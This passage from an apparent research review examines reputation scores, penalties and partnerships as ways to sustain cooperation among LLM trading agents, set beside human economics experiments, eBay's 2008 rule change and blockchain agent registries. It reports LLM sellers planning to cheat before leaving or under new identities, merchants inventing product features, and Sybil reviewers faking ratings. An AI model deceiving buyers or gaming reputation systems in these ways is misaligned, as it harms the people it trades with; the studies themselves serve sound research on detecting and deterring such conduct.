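| Weakness | Sellers planning to exploit it |
|---|---|
| Cheating before leaving the market | 100% |
| Returning under a new identity | 63% |
| Cheating in the first rounds, before ratings appear | 43% |
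| Earning ratings on cheap goods, then cheating on expensive ones | 23% |
| Cheating during the delay before new ratings show | 16% |

The sellers' actual behavior was milder, with fakes making up about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13%. They had no good reason to fear losing customers, because buyers had more money than they could spend and bought every product on offer. Lei and colleagues point out that ratings therefore changed no sale and no price, and that a seller interested only in profit should have cheated every time. The sellers may not have known this, since their prompt warned that some products might go unsold. They may have held back because they mistakenly believed that ratings mattered, or just out of a habit of honesty. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't include a market without ratings.

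Adding a financial penalty had a clearer effect. Sellers could back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8, which a deceived buyer could win by paying 1 to challenge the claim. Fakes fell to 14 of 462 sales, and honest sales rose from about 311 to 448. Everything listed sold in both conditions, so the gain came from sellers changing what they listed, not from buyers moving to honest sellers. In theory, a cheating seller earns 6 − 8p on average if buyers challenge with probability p, which is less than the 4 an honest seller earns once p is above a quarter.

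In further runs, sellers also received messages about rising fees, a price war or debt, which were meant to tempt them to cheat. But with ratings alone, there were only 7 to 10 fakes per run, compared with 46 in the ordinary market. Ratings worked the same way in both settings, so the messages or the channel that carried them must have changed sellers' conduct more than the threat of a bad rating seems to.

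### Scores that move trade

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) isolates the buyers' side of the market by making some sellers always dishonest. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers. One deceptive agent controlled up to nine of the sellers and always sold poor cars under better descriptions. When an identity's rating dropped below 0.3, the agent replaced it with a new one rated 0.8. Since these sellers could not become honest, ratings could affect only their market share and the volume of trade.

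The ratings clearly separated honest sellers, who stayed near a perfect score, from deceptive identities, which sank to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found that ordinary LLM buyers did not use this gap systematically. Even so, when nine of the twelve sellers were deceptive, they took only 10% to 17% of the revenue, so buyers must have avoided many of them by some other means, such as comparing the price with the description. Buyers also bought less as deception spread, with bids falling from about ten per step with three deceptive sellers to six with nine. With six deceptive sellers, prompting buyers to check whether a listing's price, description and rating were consistent cut the deceptive sellers' share by about 30%, while trade stayed about the same. This suggests that the number of honest sales rose without any seller becoming more honest.

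Ratings can also affect whether agents trade at all. In *House Rules*, a study of LLM agents that buy and sell code, removing public reviews cut purchases in three hours from 12.2 to 2.5 with the prompt unchanged. This is the clearest effect on participation among these markets. Whether reviews raised cooperation depends on how many of the extra purchases made with them were of good code. With reviews in place, changing who paid so that code was free to the buyer raised purchases to 32.0. Reviews are therefore only one of several things that made agents willing to trade.

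### Penalties based on complaints

A platform could penalize low-rated sellers by showing them to fewer buyers, but it seldom knows who lied. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, study LLM merchants that write product listings and invent features to win sales. When the merchants were told to be honest but were under strong pressure to compete, between 63% and 80% of the features they added were false. The platform sees only complaints, and some misled buyers never complain, while some satisfied ones complain by mistake.

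Their penalty, CARP, lowers a merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, according to its complaint rate D:

$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\ D-\tau)$$

The tolerance τ protects honest merchants from being penalized for mistaken complaints. If most merchants are nearly honest, their complaint rates cluster at the low end, and the platform can use that cluster to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints. In the simulations this rate was 5%, and Yang and colleagues forgave complaint rates up to 7.5%. The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The factor 1 + λr makes penalties harsher for trusted merchants, because buyers check their claims less carefully and their lies therefore produce fewer complaints. The platform can't measure how much less carefully buyers check, so λ rests on an assumption. With λ set to 3.6, as in the simulations, a merchant with a perfect reputation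 loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation near zero for the same excess of complaints.

Honest merchants kept all of their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under each of three standard scoring methods. Without the tolerance, they would have lost 11% of their sales under CARP. A dishonest merchant that knew the exact tolerance could fabricate a little without exceeding it and mislead about 2% of buyers. LLM merchants told to try this exceeded the tolerance and lost their reputations.

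CARP's penalty by itself did almost nothing to make merchants more honest. Yang and colleagues compared merchants under CARP with merchants that could lie freely, and gave both groups an uninformative note to reflect on their work at the same moments. The two groups fabricated at about the same rate. CARP protected buyers mainly by cutting the liars' sales, which changed market share rather than conduct. The simulation's rules made demand fall with reputation, so the lost sales didn't depend on LLM buyers noticing anything. When LLM buyers chose between an honest listing and one padded with invented features, they picked the padded one at least 80% of the time.

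Merchants lied less when a different note accompanied the penalty. After its reputation fell, the merchant read that its score and sales had dropped and that it should reverse its last change. A version of the note that stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run reduced fabrication by 57 percentage points in Gemma 3 and 62 in Llama 3.3, the two open models, and by 17 in GPT-4.1 mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the note did not stay in the prompt, merchants went back to lying as soon as their reputations recovered.

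Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty because the note has no mention of lying. That seems generous, since the note includes an explanation of what went wrong and advice on what to do about it, and the lasting version also includes an instruction not to bring the change back. The comparison note contained no such advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of following an instruction. Sending the same note to merchants whose sales had not fallen would help separate them. Fabrication remained near 50% under a plainer rule, which stated in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost buyers, so merchants don't simply obey any sentence about reputation. But the result shows only the combined effect of the penalty and the note, and a platform that controls only its ratings can't add notes to other companies' agents.

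### Trade that settles into pairs

Buyers and sellers had fixed roles in all of these markets, but in *DIAGON* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) every agent does both. The simulated labour market has 25 agents built on five models, each with one of five skills. Agents receive tasks such as analysing data or editing documents, but they can't do their own, so they post them for others to bid on. The poster picks a contractor based on the price, the proposal and the contractor's record. The contractor is guaranteed half its bid, and the poster decides how much of the other half to pay after inspecting the work. Cooperation here means paying in full for good work. Bidders can see how a poster has paid in the past.

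Posters underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Some of this was probably error, since payment hardly tracked quality for middling to poor work. No agent was told to form partnerships, but over 24 rounds many pairs came to hire each other. In all five model families, the share of trading links that were reciprocated was far above the 8% expected by chance.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents looked for partners they could trust. It may also reflect complementary skills. An agent that can write code but needs data work and one that can handle data but needs code may hire each other whether or not either keeps track of favours. The number of different trading pairs also grew over time and trade became less concentrated, so the pairs weren't closed.

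In Diagon, agents with better records of paying others tended to end up wealthier, even though each full payment leaves the poster with less money than underpaying would. The correlation was r = 0.438, which accounts for about 19% of the variation in final wealth. Contractors may have offered good payers better bids or better work. But rich agents can also afford to pay more, and some models may be better at both earning and judging work. Diagon has no version without payment records, so the correlation can't show that the records made paying worthwhile.

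Every six rounds, the market also removed the poorest agent and copied the richest, so changes in the mix of agents may have added to any effect of the records. Faster selection, which removed three agents every three rounds, lowered both the quality of work and agents' wealth. It also broke up partnerships sooner, though the experiment can't show that this caused the declines.

Showing agents which model their partners ran on had the largest effect of any change. Agents turned to partners from their own model family, and trade between families dropped sharply, with no gain in quality or wealth. Similarly, a group name led agents to favour their own group in Chen's experiments.

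Erlei and Meub's market shows a weaker version of the same shift towards lasting partners. Buyers tended to choose the same cheap expert. In seven of eight comparisons, they spread out more when they could recognise experts, as they would if some stayed with an expert they knew.

If marketplaces turn into partnerships, the effect of a score becomes hard to measure. Suppose that c/b is one third and that a score exposes a defector half the time. Early on, when agents have only a 10% chance of meeting the same partner again, the earlier formula for partnerships with a score gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is enough to support cooperation. Without a score, the figure is 0.1, which is too low. Once trade has settled and the chance of meeting again is 80%, the figure is 0.9 with a score and 0.8 without, so cooperation would survive without the score. An operator who switched the scores off at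 this point would see little change and might conclude that they had never mattered. If the operator instead compared the settled market with a newly opened one without scores, they might credit the scores with cooperation that now depends on direct reciprocity.

To separate the effect of reputation scores from the effect of recognising past partners, an experimenter has to control each independently. Erlei and Meub varied recognition but had no scores, while Diagon's agents always had both. Neither tested a market that gives every agent a new name each round but keeps its score. Agents in such a market couldn't return to a trusted partner, so any cooperation among strangers would have to come from the scores.

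## Experiments with people

*CoopEval* had no condition in which agents met new partners for many rounds without a record, so it couldn't show how much of the extra cooperation came from the record itself. Economists have made that comparison with people, using the same game for strangers, strangers with feedback and lasting partners. Few studies of AI agents compare all three in one game.

### One game, three markets

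*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) modelled online trade as a game between a buyer and a seller who each start with 35 points. The buyer can order an item for 35 points. The item is worth 50 to the buyer and costs the seller 20 to supply. After an order, the seller either ships the item or keeps the money without shipping it.

| Outcome | Buyer earns | Seller earns | Together |
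|---|---|---|---|
| No order | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Order, item shipped | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Order, nothing shipped | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Cheating moves 35 points from the buyer to the seller and leaves the total at 70. Each completed trade adds 30 points to the total. The share of encounters that end in a completed trade is therefore a good measure of total cooperation. This share is calculated over all encounters, including those in which the buyer stays out.

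In each market, 48 students played 30 rounds for real money, switching between buyer and seller. They knew when the game would end. In the strangers market, no buyer met the same seller twice, and buyers knew nothing about a seller's past. The feedback market used the same pairing schedule, but buyers first saw all the seller's earlier shipping decisions. In the partners market, the same two people stayed together throughout. They saw the same kind of record, although it only repeated what they had already experienced.

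The shipping rates below come from a companion paper, *Trust among Internet Traders* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004). The shares of completed trades come from *The Limits of Trust in Economic Transactions* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2008).

| Market | Buyers who ordered | Orders shipped | Encounters ending in a completed trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 39% | 14% |
| Strangers with feedback | 56% | 73% | 41% |
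| Partners | 83% | 87% | 74% |

Out of 720 encounters in each market, feedback raised the number of completed trades from about 100 to 295, and partnership raised it to about 530. Each market had only three sessions, but the differences in completed trades are statistically significant. The difference in buying between the two strangers markets is less certain (p = 0.08).

Trade in the strangers market started fairly high and then collapsed. Ordering is worthwhile only if the chance of delivery is at least 70%, and buyers soon learned that it was far lower. In a separate classroom experiment, where people played the game once, 27% of buyers ordered and 37% of sellers were willing to ship. This implies completed trades in about 10% of encounters, close to the 14% over 30 rounds without feedback. If language models behave similarly, *CoopEval*'s single games were a reasonable baseline, and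 most of the gain it found under reputation came from the record.

### Where the extra trades came from

Both strangers markets used the same pairing schedule, so feedback couldn't change who met whom. But buyers could refuse to order, so feedback might only have shifted their orders towards sellers who would have shipped anyway.

The figures make that very unlikely. Buyers in the strangers market couldn't tell sellers apart, so its 39% shipping rate is a fair estimate of how often sellers would ship without feedback. If feedback hadn't changed sellers' conduct, even buyers who always guessed correctly could have completed trades in only about 39% of encounters. The feedback market reached 41% even though its buyers often misjudged sellers and 27% of their orders never arrived, so sellers must have become more honest.

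The pattern of trade in the feedback market also suggests an incentive effect. Trade was fairly steady until it collapsed in the last two rounds, when a good record had almost no future value.

Buyers gave sellers an incentive to ship by ordering 65% of the time from those who had shipped their last order and 33% of the time from those who hadn't. Buyers' refusals prevented some trades, but total trade still rose because sellers had more reason to ship and buyers had more reason to order.

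The experimenters' feedback was automatic and always true, so it probably worked better than feedback that traders write themselves. Traders tend to return praise for praise and complaint for complaint. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) found in *Engineering Trust* that this distorts the information and reduces both trust and trade.

### Why a record is worth less than a partner

The partners market completed 1.8 times as many trades as the feedback market. In standard theory, the two should have performed equally well, because a seller who expects a buyer to punish cheating should behave the same whether that buyer is the one they cheated or someone else. The human players whom Gao and Raffo used for comparison similarly cooperated about twice as often with fixed partners as with shuffled ones.

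Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap to who benefits from trust and honesty. In the feedback market, ordering from an untested seller earned the buyer 31 points on average, compared with 35 for not ordering and 40 for ordering from a seller who had shipped last time. The first buyer to try a seller therefore gives up points, on average, to produce information that only later buyers can use. A buyer with a lasting partner can use what it learns, and 93% of buyers in the partners market ordered from an untested seller, compared with 77% in the feedback market.

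Honest sellers also make buyers more willing to order from other sellers. In the feedback market, when a seller had shipped its last order, buyers ordered 67% of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but 58% of the time if a different seller had cheated them. In a partnership, the honest seller gets the benefit of the buyer's increased willingness to order.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much a seller lost in later orders by cheating. In the feedback market, a seller whose last order went unshipped waited about three selling turns for the next order, while a seller in good standing would have received about two orders in that time. Cheating therefore gained the seller 20 points but lost about one order, worth 15 points to an honest seller. In the partners market, buyers ordered 97% of the time after a delivery and 36% after being cheated, so a seller who cheated lost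 about 1.7 orders, or 26 points. By this estimate, only partners had a strong enough incentive to ship. The true loss in the feedback market was higher, because buyers also looked at older entries, and people who shipped more did earn more there.

Partners could also retaliate in a way that strangers couldn't. Because the players switched roles, a cheated buyer could later, as a seller, take the same partner's money and ship nothing. Sellers in the feedback market couldn't do this to a known cheat because they saw no record of the buyer's conduct. Some of the gap may therefore come from retaliation rather than from who benefits from information.

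Bolton and Ockenfels describe a follow-up experiment in which each buyer chose between two sellers. Competition always increased the total gains from trade, and when it was strong enough, it largely removed the partners' advantage. Buyers usually avoided sellers with bad records, even when those sellers offered a substantial discount. Letting buyers choose redirected orders, but it also made a bad record cost sellers more, which raised the total gains.

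### Groups formed by contribution

Sorting people into groups can create an incentive to cooperate even without a record of the past, if people know their current behavior will determine their group. In *Near-Efficient Equilibria in Contribution-Based Competitive Grouping*, Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues (2010) tested this with a public goods game for 12 players. Each player divided 100 tokens between a private account and a group account. Each token in the group account paid half a token to each of the group's four members, so it doubled in value but returned only half a token to the player who contributed it.

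After everyone had decided, the computer ranked the players by contribution. It put the top four in one group, the next four in a second and the bottom four in a third. The players knew this rule and saw the full ranking after every round.

In a randomly formed group, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. Under the ranking rule, the players can settle into an equilibrium in which ten contribute everything and two contribute nothing. Eight of the ten contributors fill the top two groups and earn 200 each. The other two, picked by chance, join the non-contributors and earn 100 each. A contributor can therefore expect 180, but would earn only 150 by switching to zero, because the bottom group would then have just one contributor. A non-contributor earns 200 and could expect only about 186 by contributing everything, so nobody gains by changing.

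Players contributed an average of 83.8 tokens, close to the 83.3 predicted at this equilibrium, and contributions stayed high for all 80 rounds. When each token paid group members only 0.3, the average was 70.1, against a prediction of 75. The learning agents in the merit-matching simulations had to discover such incentives by trial and error, but people reached the predicted level by the second round.

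These contributions look like a real increase in the total. Every token in the group account creates the same value whichever group receives it, so sorting alone couldn't have added anything. Most players kept switching between large contributions and none, so the rule didn't simply separate generous people from selfish ones. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues had no comparison group with random assignment, but contributions in randomly regrouped public goods games usually decline over the rounds.

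In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments* (Page, Putterman and Unel, 2005), people said whom they wanted in their group. Contributions and efficiency rose, and the earlier a group formed, the more it contributed. The process therefore both raised cooperation and sorted people by how much they contributed. Here too, the players knew how groups formed. Page and colleagues caution that the process worked under favourable conditions, with balanced opportunities to enter and leave groups.

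A platform that sorted agents by a secret rule would lose this incentive, because agents couldn't try to earn a better group. It might still raise total contributions if agents give more among generous partners. The model in *Disposition, History and Contributions in Public Goods Experiments* (Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and colleagues) predicts that grouping cooperative people together raises their contributions and sometimes sustains them. But the people left in the other groups might contribute less. *The Ecology of Collective Action* (Ones and Putterman, 2004) reports that grouping less cooperative people with those willing to punish free riders can be significantly more efficient than grouping similar people together, as long as the group excludes people who retaliate against cooperators.

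### Networks with removable links

*The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation* (Gallo and Yan, 2015) varied what people knew in networks where they could keep some partners and drop others. Knowing everybody's past conduct was crucial to high cooperation and earnings. Knowing who was linked to whom had no effect on overall cooperation. When people had both kinds of information, however, cooperators formed a separate community and did better than the rest, so adding information about links reallocated the benefits of cooperation.

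The information in a score can also affect who deals with whom. In an online experiment, 1,073 Americans played in 40 networks of about 27 people. Each round, players could send up to 50 units to each partner, who received double the amount. Every four rounds, they could cut one link and propose another. Scores showed the average amount a player had given over the last three rounds.

In one condition, players didn't know each other's political party. In the other three, they did, and the score covered either a player's conduct towards everyone, conduct towards the player's own party only, or conduct towards each party separately. Early cooperation was lowest when scores covered only conduct towards a player's own party. Players in that condition also preferred new partners from their own party, and someone from the other party needed a score 23 points higher to be equally attractive. When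 a single score covered conduct towards everyone, the difference was still about 18 points.

By the end, cooperation was high in all four conditions, but the networks were more politically segregated under these two kinds of score than when parties were hidden. Separate scores for each party prevented most of that segregation, and cooperation was higher with them throughout. Every condition had scores, so the experiment can't show the effect of having a score. The cooperation rates also cover only the links that remained, and some players became isolated.

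LLM agents may need similar safeguards. Chen's agents favoured their own groups, even though the group names were arbitrary, and Diagon's agents traded mostly within their own model family once they could see which family other agents belonged to. A score that shows how an agent treats outsiders might counteract this favouritism, though neither study tested one.

### What should carry over to software agents

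The incentives in these experiments come from the payoffs, so they should apply to any agent that takes its future earnings into account. Trying an untested seller is costly for software too, but a company that runs many buying agents can share what each one learns among them, keeping much of the benefit that a single human buyer gives away.

Knowing which round is the last may reduce cooperation more among AI agents than among people. People kept trading until the last two rounds, whereas most of the models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* hardly cooperated once they knew when the game would end. However, the models had instructions to reason backwards from the end, which people seldom do for more than a few steps.

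Reputation among people may also depend on buyers believing that some sellers are honest even when cheating would earn them more. If everyone knew that no seller would ship in the last round, theory predicts that buyers wouldn't buy in that round, so sellers would have no reason to ship in the round before, and so on back to the first. Bolton and colleagues traced much of this honesty to a concern for fair shares. When the buyer received 70 extra points whatever happened, the share of sellers willing to ship fell from 37% to 7%. A language model may be honest because of its training, but there is little reason to expect its honesty to depend on the buyer's income in the same way.

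People also dislike being cheated by another person more than losing the same amount by chance, and they carry a bad experience over to the next seller. An agent that starts each session without memories can't carry over earlier experiences, so it might rely more on the seller's actual record. This could narrow the gap in cooperation between feedback systems and fixed partnerships. But the gap probably doesn't depend on human feelings alone, because the models in *CoopEval* also cooperated far more with fixed partners than with changing partners whose records they could see.

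Software agents may cope better than people with scores that already include a judgment. Bolton and Ockenfels describe a helping game in which people saw either records of past acts or a label based on the stern judging rule. In theory the label should have supported full cooperation and the records should not have, but people helped less when they saw the label. They seemed to have trouble with a report that filtered the actions for them. LLM agents made good use of one-digit ratings once the prompt explained them, but those ratings simply marked approval or warning, which is much easier to follow than stern judging.

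## Field evidence: online marketplaces and agent registries

In the laboratory, Bolton and colleagues could run the same market with and without feedback. Economists can rarely make that comparison in working marketplaces, so they study changes in the rules instead. Two groups studied a rule change that eBay made in May 2008, and they disagreed about whether its main effect was to make sellers more honest or to take business away from dishonest ones.

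### What eBay's rule change did

Until 2008, eBay buyers and sellers could give each other negative or neutral ratings, and sellers often used theirs to punish criticism. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) reports that when a buyer left a negative or neutral rating first, the seller gave the buyer a negative or neutral rating 37% of the time, compared with 0.04% when the buyer's rating was positive. In 2008, eBay limited sellers to giving buyers a positive rating or none, so buyers could complain more safely.

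The ordinary ratings are a poor measure of sellers' conduct after the 2008 rule, because the rule changed what buyers were willing to write. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, instead used detailed ratings, which the rule didn't affect. Since 2007, buyers had also been able to give sellers one to five stars for description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only a twelve-month average of these ratings and couldn't tell who had marked them down.

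Klein and colleagues sampled about 15,000 users who were selling in five categories in May 2007 and followed them until July 2009. To account for the twelve-month averaging, they related each seller's score to the share of its ratings that came after the change. Comparing each seller only with itself, they estimate that detailed ratings rose by 0.058 stars from an average of 4.71. Sellers who were below the median before the change gained 0.090 stars, and those above it gained 0.032. The overall gain is small in stars but equals about 0.3 standard deviations, because sellers' scores were very close together.

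Bad sellers leaving the market can't explain this result, because each seller is compared with itself. Klein and colleagues also found that sellers didn't leave at a higher rate. They conclude that even bad sellers found it cheaper to improve than to leave, which would be an incentive effect.

Hui and colleagues had data on all electronics transactions from July 2007 to July 2009, including disputes. After the change, the share of negative ratings fell by 50%, low detailed ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. They attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or selling less, and the rest to better conduct.

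Such a split depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose two sellers make 100 sales each, and 2% of the first seller's buyers and 20% of the second's have a bad experience. Later the first makes 150 sales with the same 2% rate, while the second makes 50 and its rate falls to 10%. Bad experiences drop by 14, from 22 to 8. If the sales figures are changed first, the shift in business accounts for 9 of the 14, or 64%. If the rates are changed first, the shift accounts for only 4, or 29%. Hui and colleagues describe both orders in their theoretical discussion.

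Hui and colleagues also dispute Klein and colleagues' conclusion about sellers leaving. Klein's sellers had already been active for a year when the rule changed, and established sellers are less likely to quit. Bad sellers can also lose business without leaving. When Hui and colleagues applied their method to Klein's data, they still attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to bad sellers losing business. In their own data, the estimated rise in exits was 16.5% or 1.6%, depending on how long a seller had to be inactive to count as gone, so their evidence that bad sellers shrank is stronger than their evidence that bad sellers left.

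Both studies find that conduct improved, but neither measures total cooperation. Hui and colleagues count bad experiences. If a seller with 90 good sales and 10 bad ones leaves and no other seller serves its customers, bad experiences fall by 10 and good sales by 90. In Klein and colleagues' sample, the number of users with enough detailed ratings to have a public score fell from 4,429 to 3,272 in the year after the change. The average number of ratings per scored user barely moved, so these users received about 27% fewer ratings in total. That drop could easily outweigh a small improvement in conduct per sale.

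This doesn't show that eBay as a whole had fewer good sales, because the sample couldn't include sellers who joined after May 2007 and the change coincided with a recession. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes for the improvements they found, since the new rule applied to the whole site and left no comparison group. Both studies compare a better reputation system with a worse one, so they can't show how eBay would have done with no ratings.

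Earlier work by Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) followed individual eBay sellers. According to Hui and colleagues, it found that a seller became significantly more likely to leave the site after its first negative rating. Klein and colleagues report that it also found that sellers received more negative feedback just before they left than their lifetime average. Bad ratings may have driven some sellers out, while others may have already planned to leave and stopped taking care because their ratings no longer mattered, much as trade in the laboratory feedback market collapsed in the last two rounds.

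### A public registry for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for giving software agents an identity and a feedback record on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Each agent gets a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. The token's owner can transfer it to somebody else, and the feedback stays attached to the token.

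Any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators can post feedback. Each record consists of a number and two free-form labels for what the number measures. The reviewer can link to proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. The registry has no official score. A program reading it specifies which reviewers to count and receives the mean of their ratings. The standard leaves more sophisticated scoring and protection against fake reviewers to outside services.

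Another registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes it as not yet meaningfully populated.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They looked for Sybil reviewers (multiple accounts controlled by one party) by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account.

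| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback from suspected Sybil reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

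In the largest groups of reviewers with a shared source of money, reviewers moved through long lists of agents using the same labels and similar scores, which looks automated. The shared source alone doesn't prove that they are working together, since unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. At least 98.7% of records on every blockchain had no evidence of a payment or task behind them.

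Among agents that also had other feedback, the suspected fake feedback raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points, but lowered the median score on BNB Smart Chain by 9 and hardly changed it on Base.

A single rating can destroy an agent's reputation, because the registry accepts almost any number and one extreme value can shift an average a long way. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would stop that attack, but the median agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. That rating costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

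An agent that can buy a good score this cheaply has little reason to earn one by giving up gains to behave well. As in the earlier example, sorting by such scores would stop favouring cooperators if the scores misclassified more than about a fifth of agents. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure that error rate or study whether manipulation affected later dealings.

### Cairn's scores and what they respond to

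Cairn is a reputation service that AI agents can consult before using a tool, a data source or another agent, and they can add their own rating afterward. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues designed it so that no single rating counts for much and ratings count for less as they age (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026).

For each agent, Cairn keeps two running totals, α for good outcomes and β for bad ones, and both start at 1. A rating s between 0 and 1 adds s to α and 1 − s to β, or a fraction of those amounts if the evidence is weak. Whatever the ratings have added halves every three days. If n is the amount of rating evidence left, the score is

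$$\text{score} = \frac{n}{n+3}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} + \frac{3}{n+3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}$$

An unrated agent scores 0.5, and one rating of 0 lowers that only to 0.458. An agent with 20 fresh perfect ratings scores 0.90. After twelve days without new ratings, those 20 count as only 1.25, and the score falls to 0.56. Cairn would then no longer recommend the agent, because the confidence attached to its score, n/(n + 3), where n is the decayed number of ratings, has dropped just below the required 0.3.

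A bad record fades equally fast. The score of an agent with 20 ratings of 0 rises from 0.10 to 0.44 in the same twelve days, which is close to a newcomer's score. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, some agents worked well at first and then started giving wrong answers. The scorer detected 95% of them within the run, but they regained work as the evidence faded and had to be detected again.

The simulations used a slightly more cautious formula, with 5 in place of 3. Scores tracked agents' true accuracy closely when raters were honest. They withstood slander and collusion as long as most raters were honest, but failed abruptly once honest raters lost their majority. If Xiong and colleagues' estimates are right, feedback on Base and BNB Smart Chain is far beyond that point.

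Cairn's accuracy also depended on how agents used the scores. When they chose partners at random, Cairn identified nearly all the agents that always gave wrong answers. Its F1 score was 1.00, a measure that combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of accusations that were correct. The F1 score was 0.94 when agents favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused any partner below a fixed standard, because agents without work received no further ratings. That standard included a minimum level of confidence, so taken literally it would also exclude every unrated newcomer.

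All the simulated agents followed fixed rules. The tests therefore show when scores reflect conduct, but they can't show whether scores improve it.

The production case study has the same limitation. Chard and colleagues took the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and had a language model rate three comments by each. About 73% of agents averaged above 0.65 and 10% below 0.35. The low-rated comments were mostly lazy or self-promoting rather than malicious. A second model's ratings correlated strongly with the first's (r = 0.85).

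A model's ratings of agents' comments had almost no correlation with karma, Moltbook's own score (r = 0.02). Median karma was 117 among low-rated agents and 116 among high-rated ones. If the model's judgments are sound, an agent seeking karma had little reason to write better comments. The study measured comment quality at one point in time, not cooperation, and didn't test whether agents changed their behavior after being rated.

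### Walking away from a bad reputation

Even an accurate reputation score deters cheating much less if an agent can abandon it by registering again, because the agent need never be worse off than a newcomer. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice between keeping a reputation and sacrificing it for gain.

In their model, an agent's business depends on both its score and how much evidence supports the score. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business and can spend money on quality to improve its future score. A dishonest one takes a share θ of the business it is handling, then starts again with little or no reputation. Leaving out the cost of quality and any deposit the agent must post, cheating is more profitable when

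$$\theta v - \kappa + \gamma W_{\text{new}} > f v + \gamma W_{\text{old}}$$

Here v is the agent's current business and κ is the cost of re-entering the market. W is the value of future earnings under the new or the old identity, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose an agent handles 100 per period, earns a 10% fee and could steal 80%, with γ = 0.9. Staying honest is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Suppose also that a new identity gets no business at first, then as much as the old one. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

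| Periods without business after cheating | Value of cheating, before re-entry cost | Re-entry cost needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 70 |
| 5 | 133 | 33 |
| 10 | 111 | 11 |
| 15 | 99 | 0 |
| Never regains business | 80 | 0 |

These values assume that the agent cheats once and is honest afterwards. An agent planning to cheat repeatedly would gain more whenever cheating was profitable, but the re-entry cost needed to deter it would be the same. A deposit that the agent loses if caught can replace the re-entry cost. With a five-period wait, the deposit would have to be about a third of the business handled. Cheap fake reviews weaken deterrence because they shorten the wait.

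Gatta and colleagues show that a larger reputation can increase an agent's temptation to cheat, because the agent has more to steal as well as more to lose. If reputations change very slowly, an extra unit of business is worth f/(1 − γ) to an agent that stays honest and θ to one that steals it. In the example, these values are 1.0 and 0.8, so a growing reputation makes honesty more attractive. With γ = 0.8, the value of staying honest drops to 0.5, and each additional customer makes cheating more attractive.

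They also find that forcing a cheater to start over with a new reputation usually deters cheating more than letting it keep its damaged one, provided the damaged one is still worth more.

Making newcomers wait restores the incentive to cooperate, but honest newcomers have to wait too. If agents last 100 periods on average, a 15-period wait prevents about 15% of their potential dealings. A platform where new identities are easy to create may therefore have to give up some cooperation now to protect the rest.

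### Who has the reputation?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation systems for AI agents have a more basic problem than how easily agents can change names. Reputation relies on the rated party remaining the same, behaving consistently and caring about losing its good name. A language-model agent combines a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of them while keeping the name. A prompt can change its persona, its memory can be deleted, and anyone with the files can copy it. A record earned under one configuration may therefore be a poor guide to the agent's behavior under the next.

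They add that a model doesn't learn from a sanction as a person does, because using the model leaves its weights unchanged. They conclude that reputation is therefore structurally unsuited to such agents, and that rules and monitoring should constrain them before they act.

The best response is to make the operator accountable. The person or company that runs an agent chooses its model and instructions, receives its earnings and usually outlasts any one version. If a bad rating reduces the operator's income, the operator has a reason to deploy a more honest agent, even if the agent remembers nothing. Gatta and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's visible identity from the accountable party behind it, who may face legal claims or exclusion from the platform.

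Experiments with LLM agents also weaken the claim that a sanction works only if the agent feels it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the prospect of a bad report lowering their future payoffs was enough to make two reasoning models cooperate.

However, holding operators accountable doesn't make an agent's old record informative about a new configuration. An operator could build a good reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheaper one. A platform would need to record such changes and perhaps discount earlier ratings. It would also have to prevent operators from abandoning their own identities, or the reset problem would recur with operators instead of agents.

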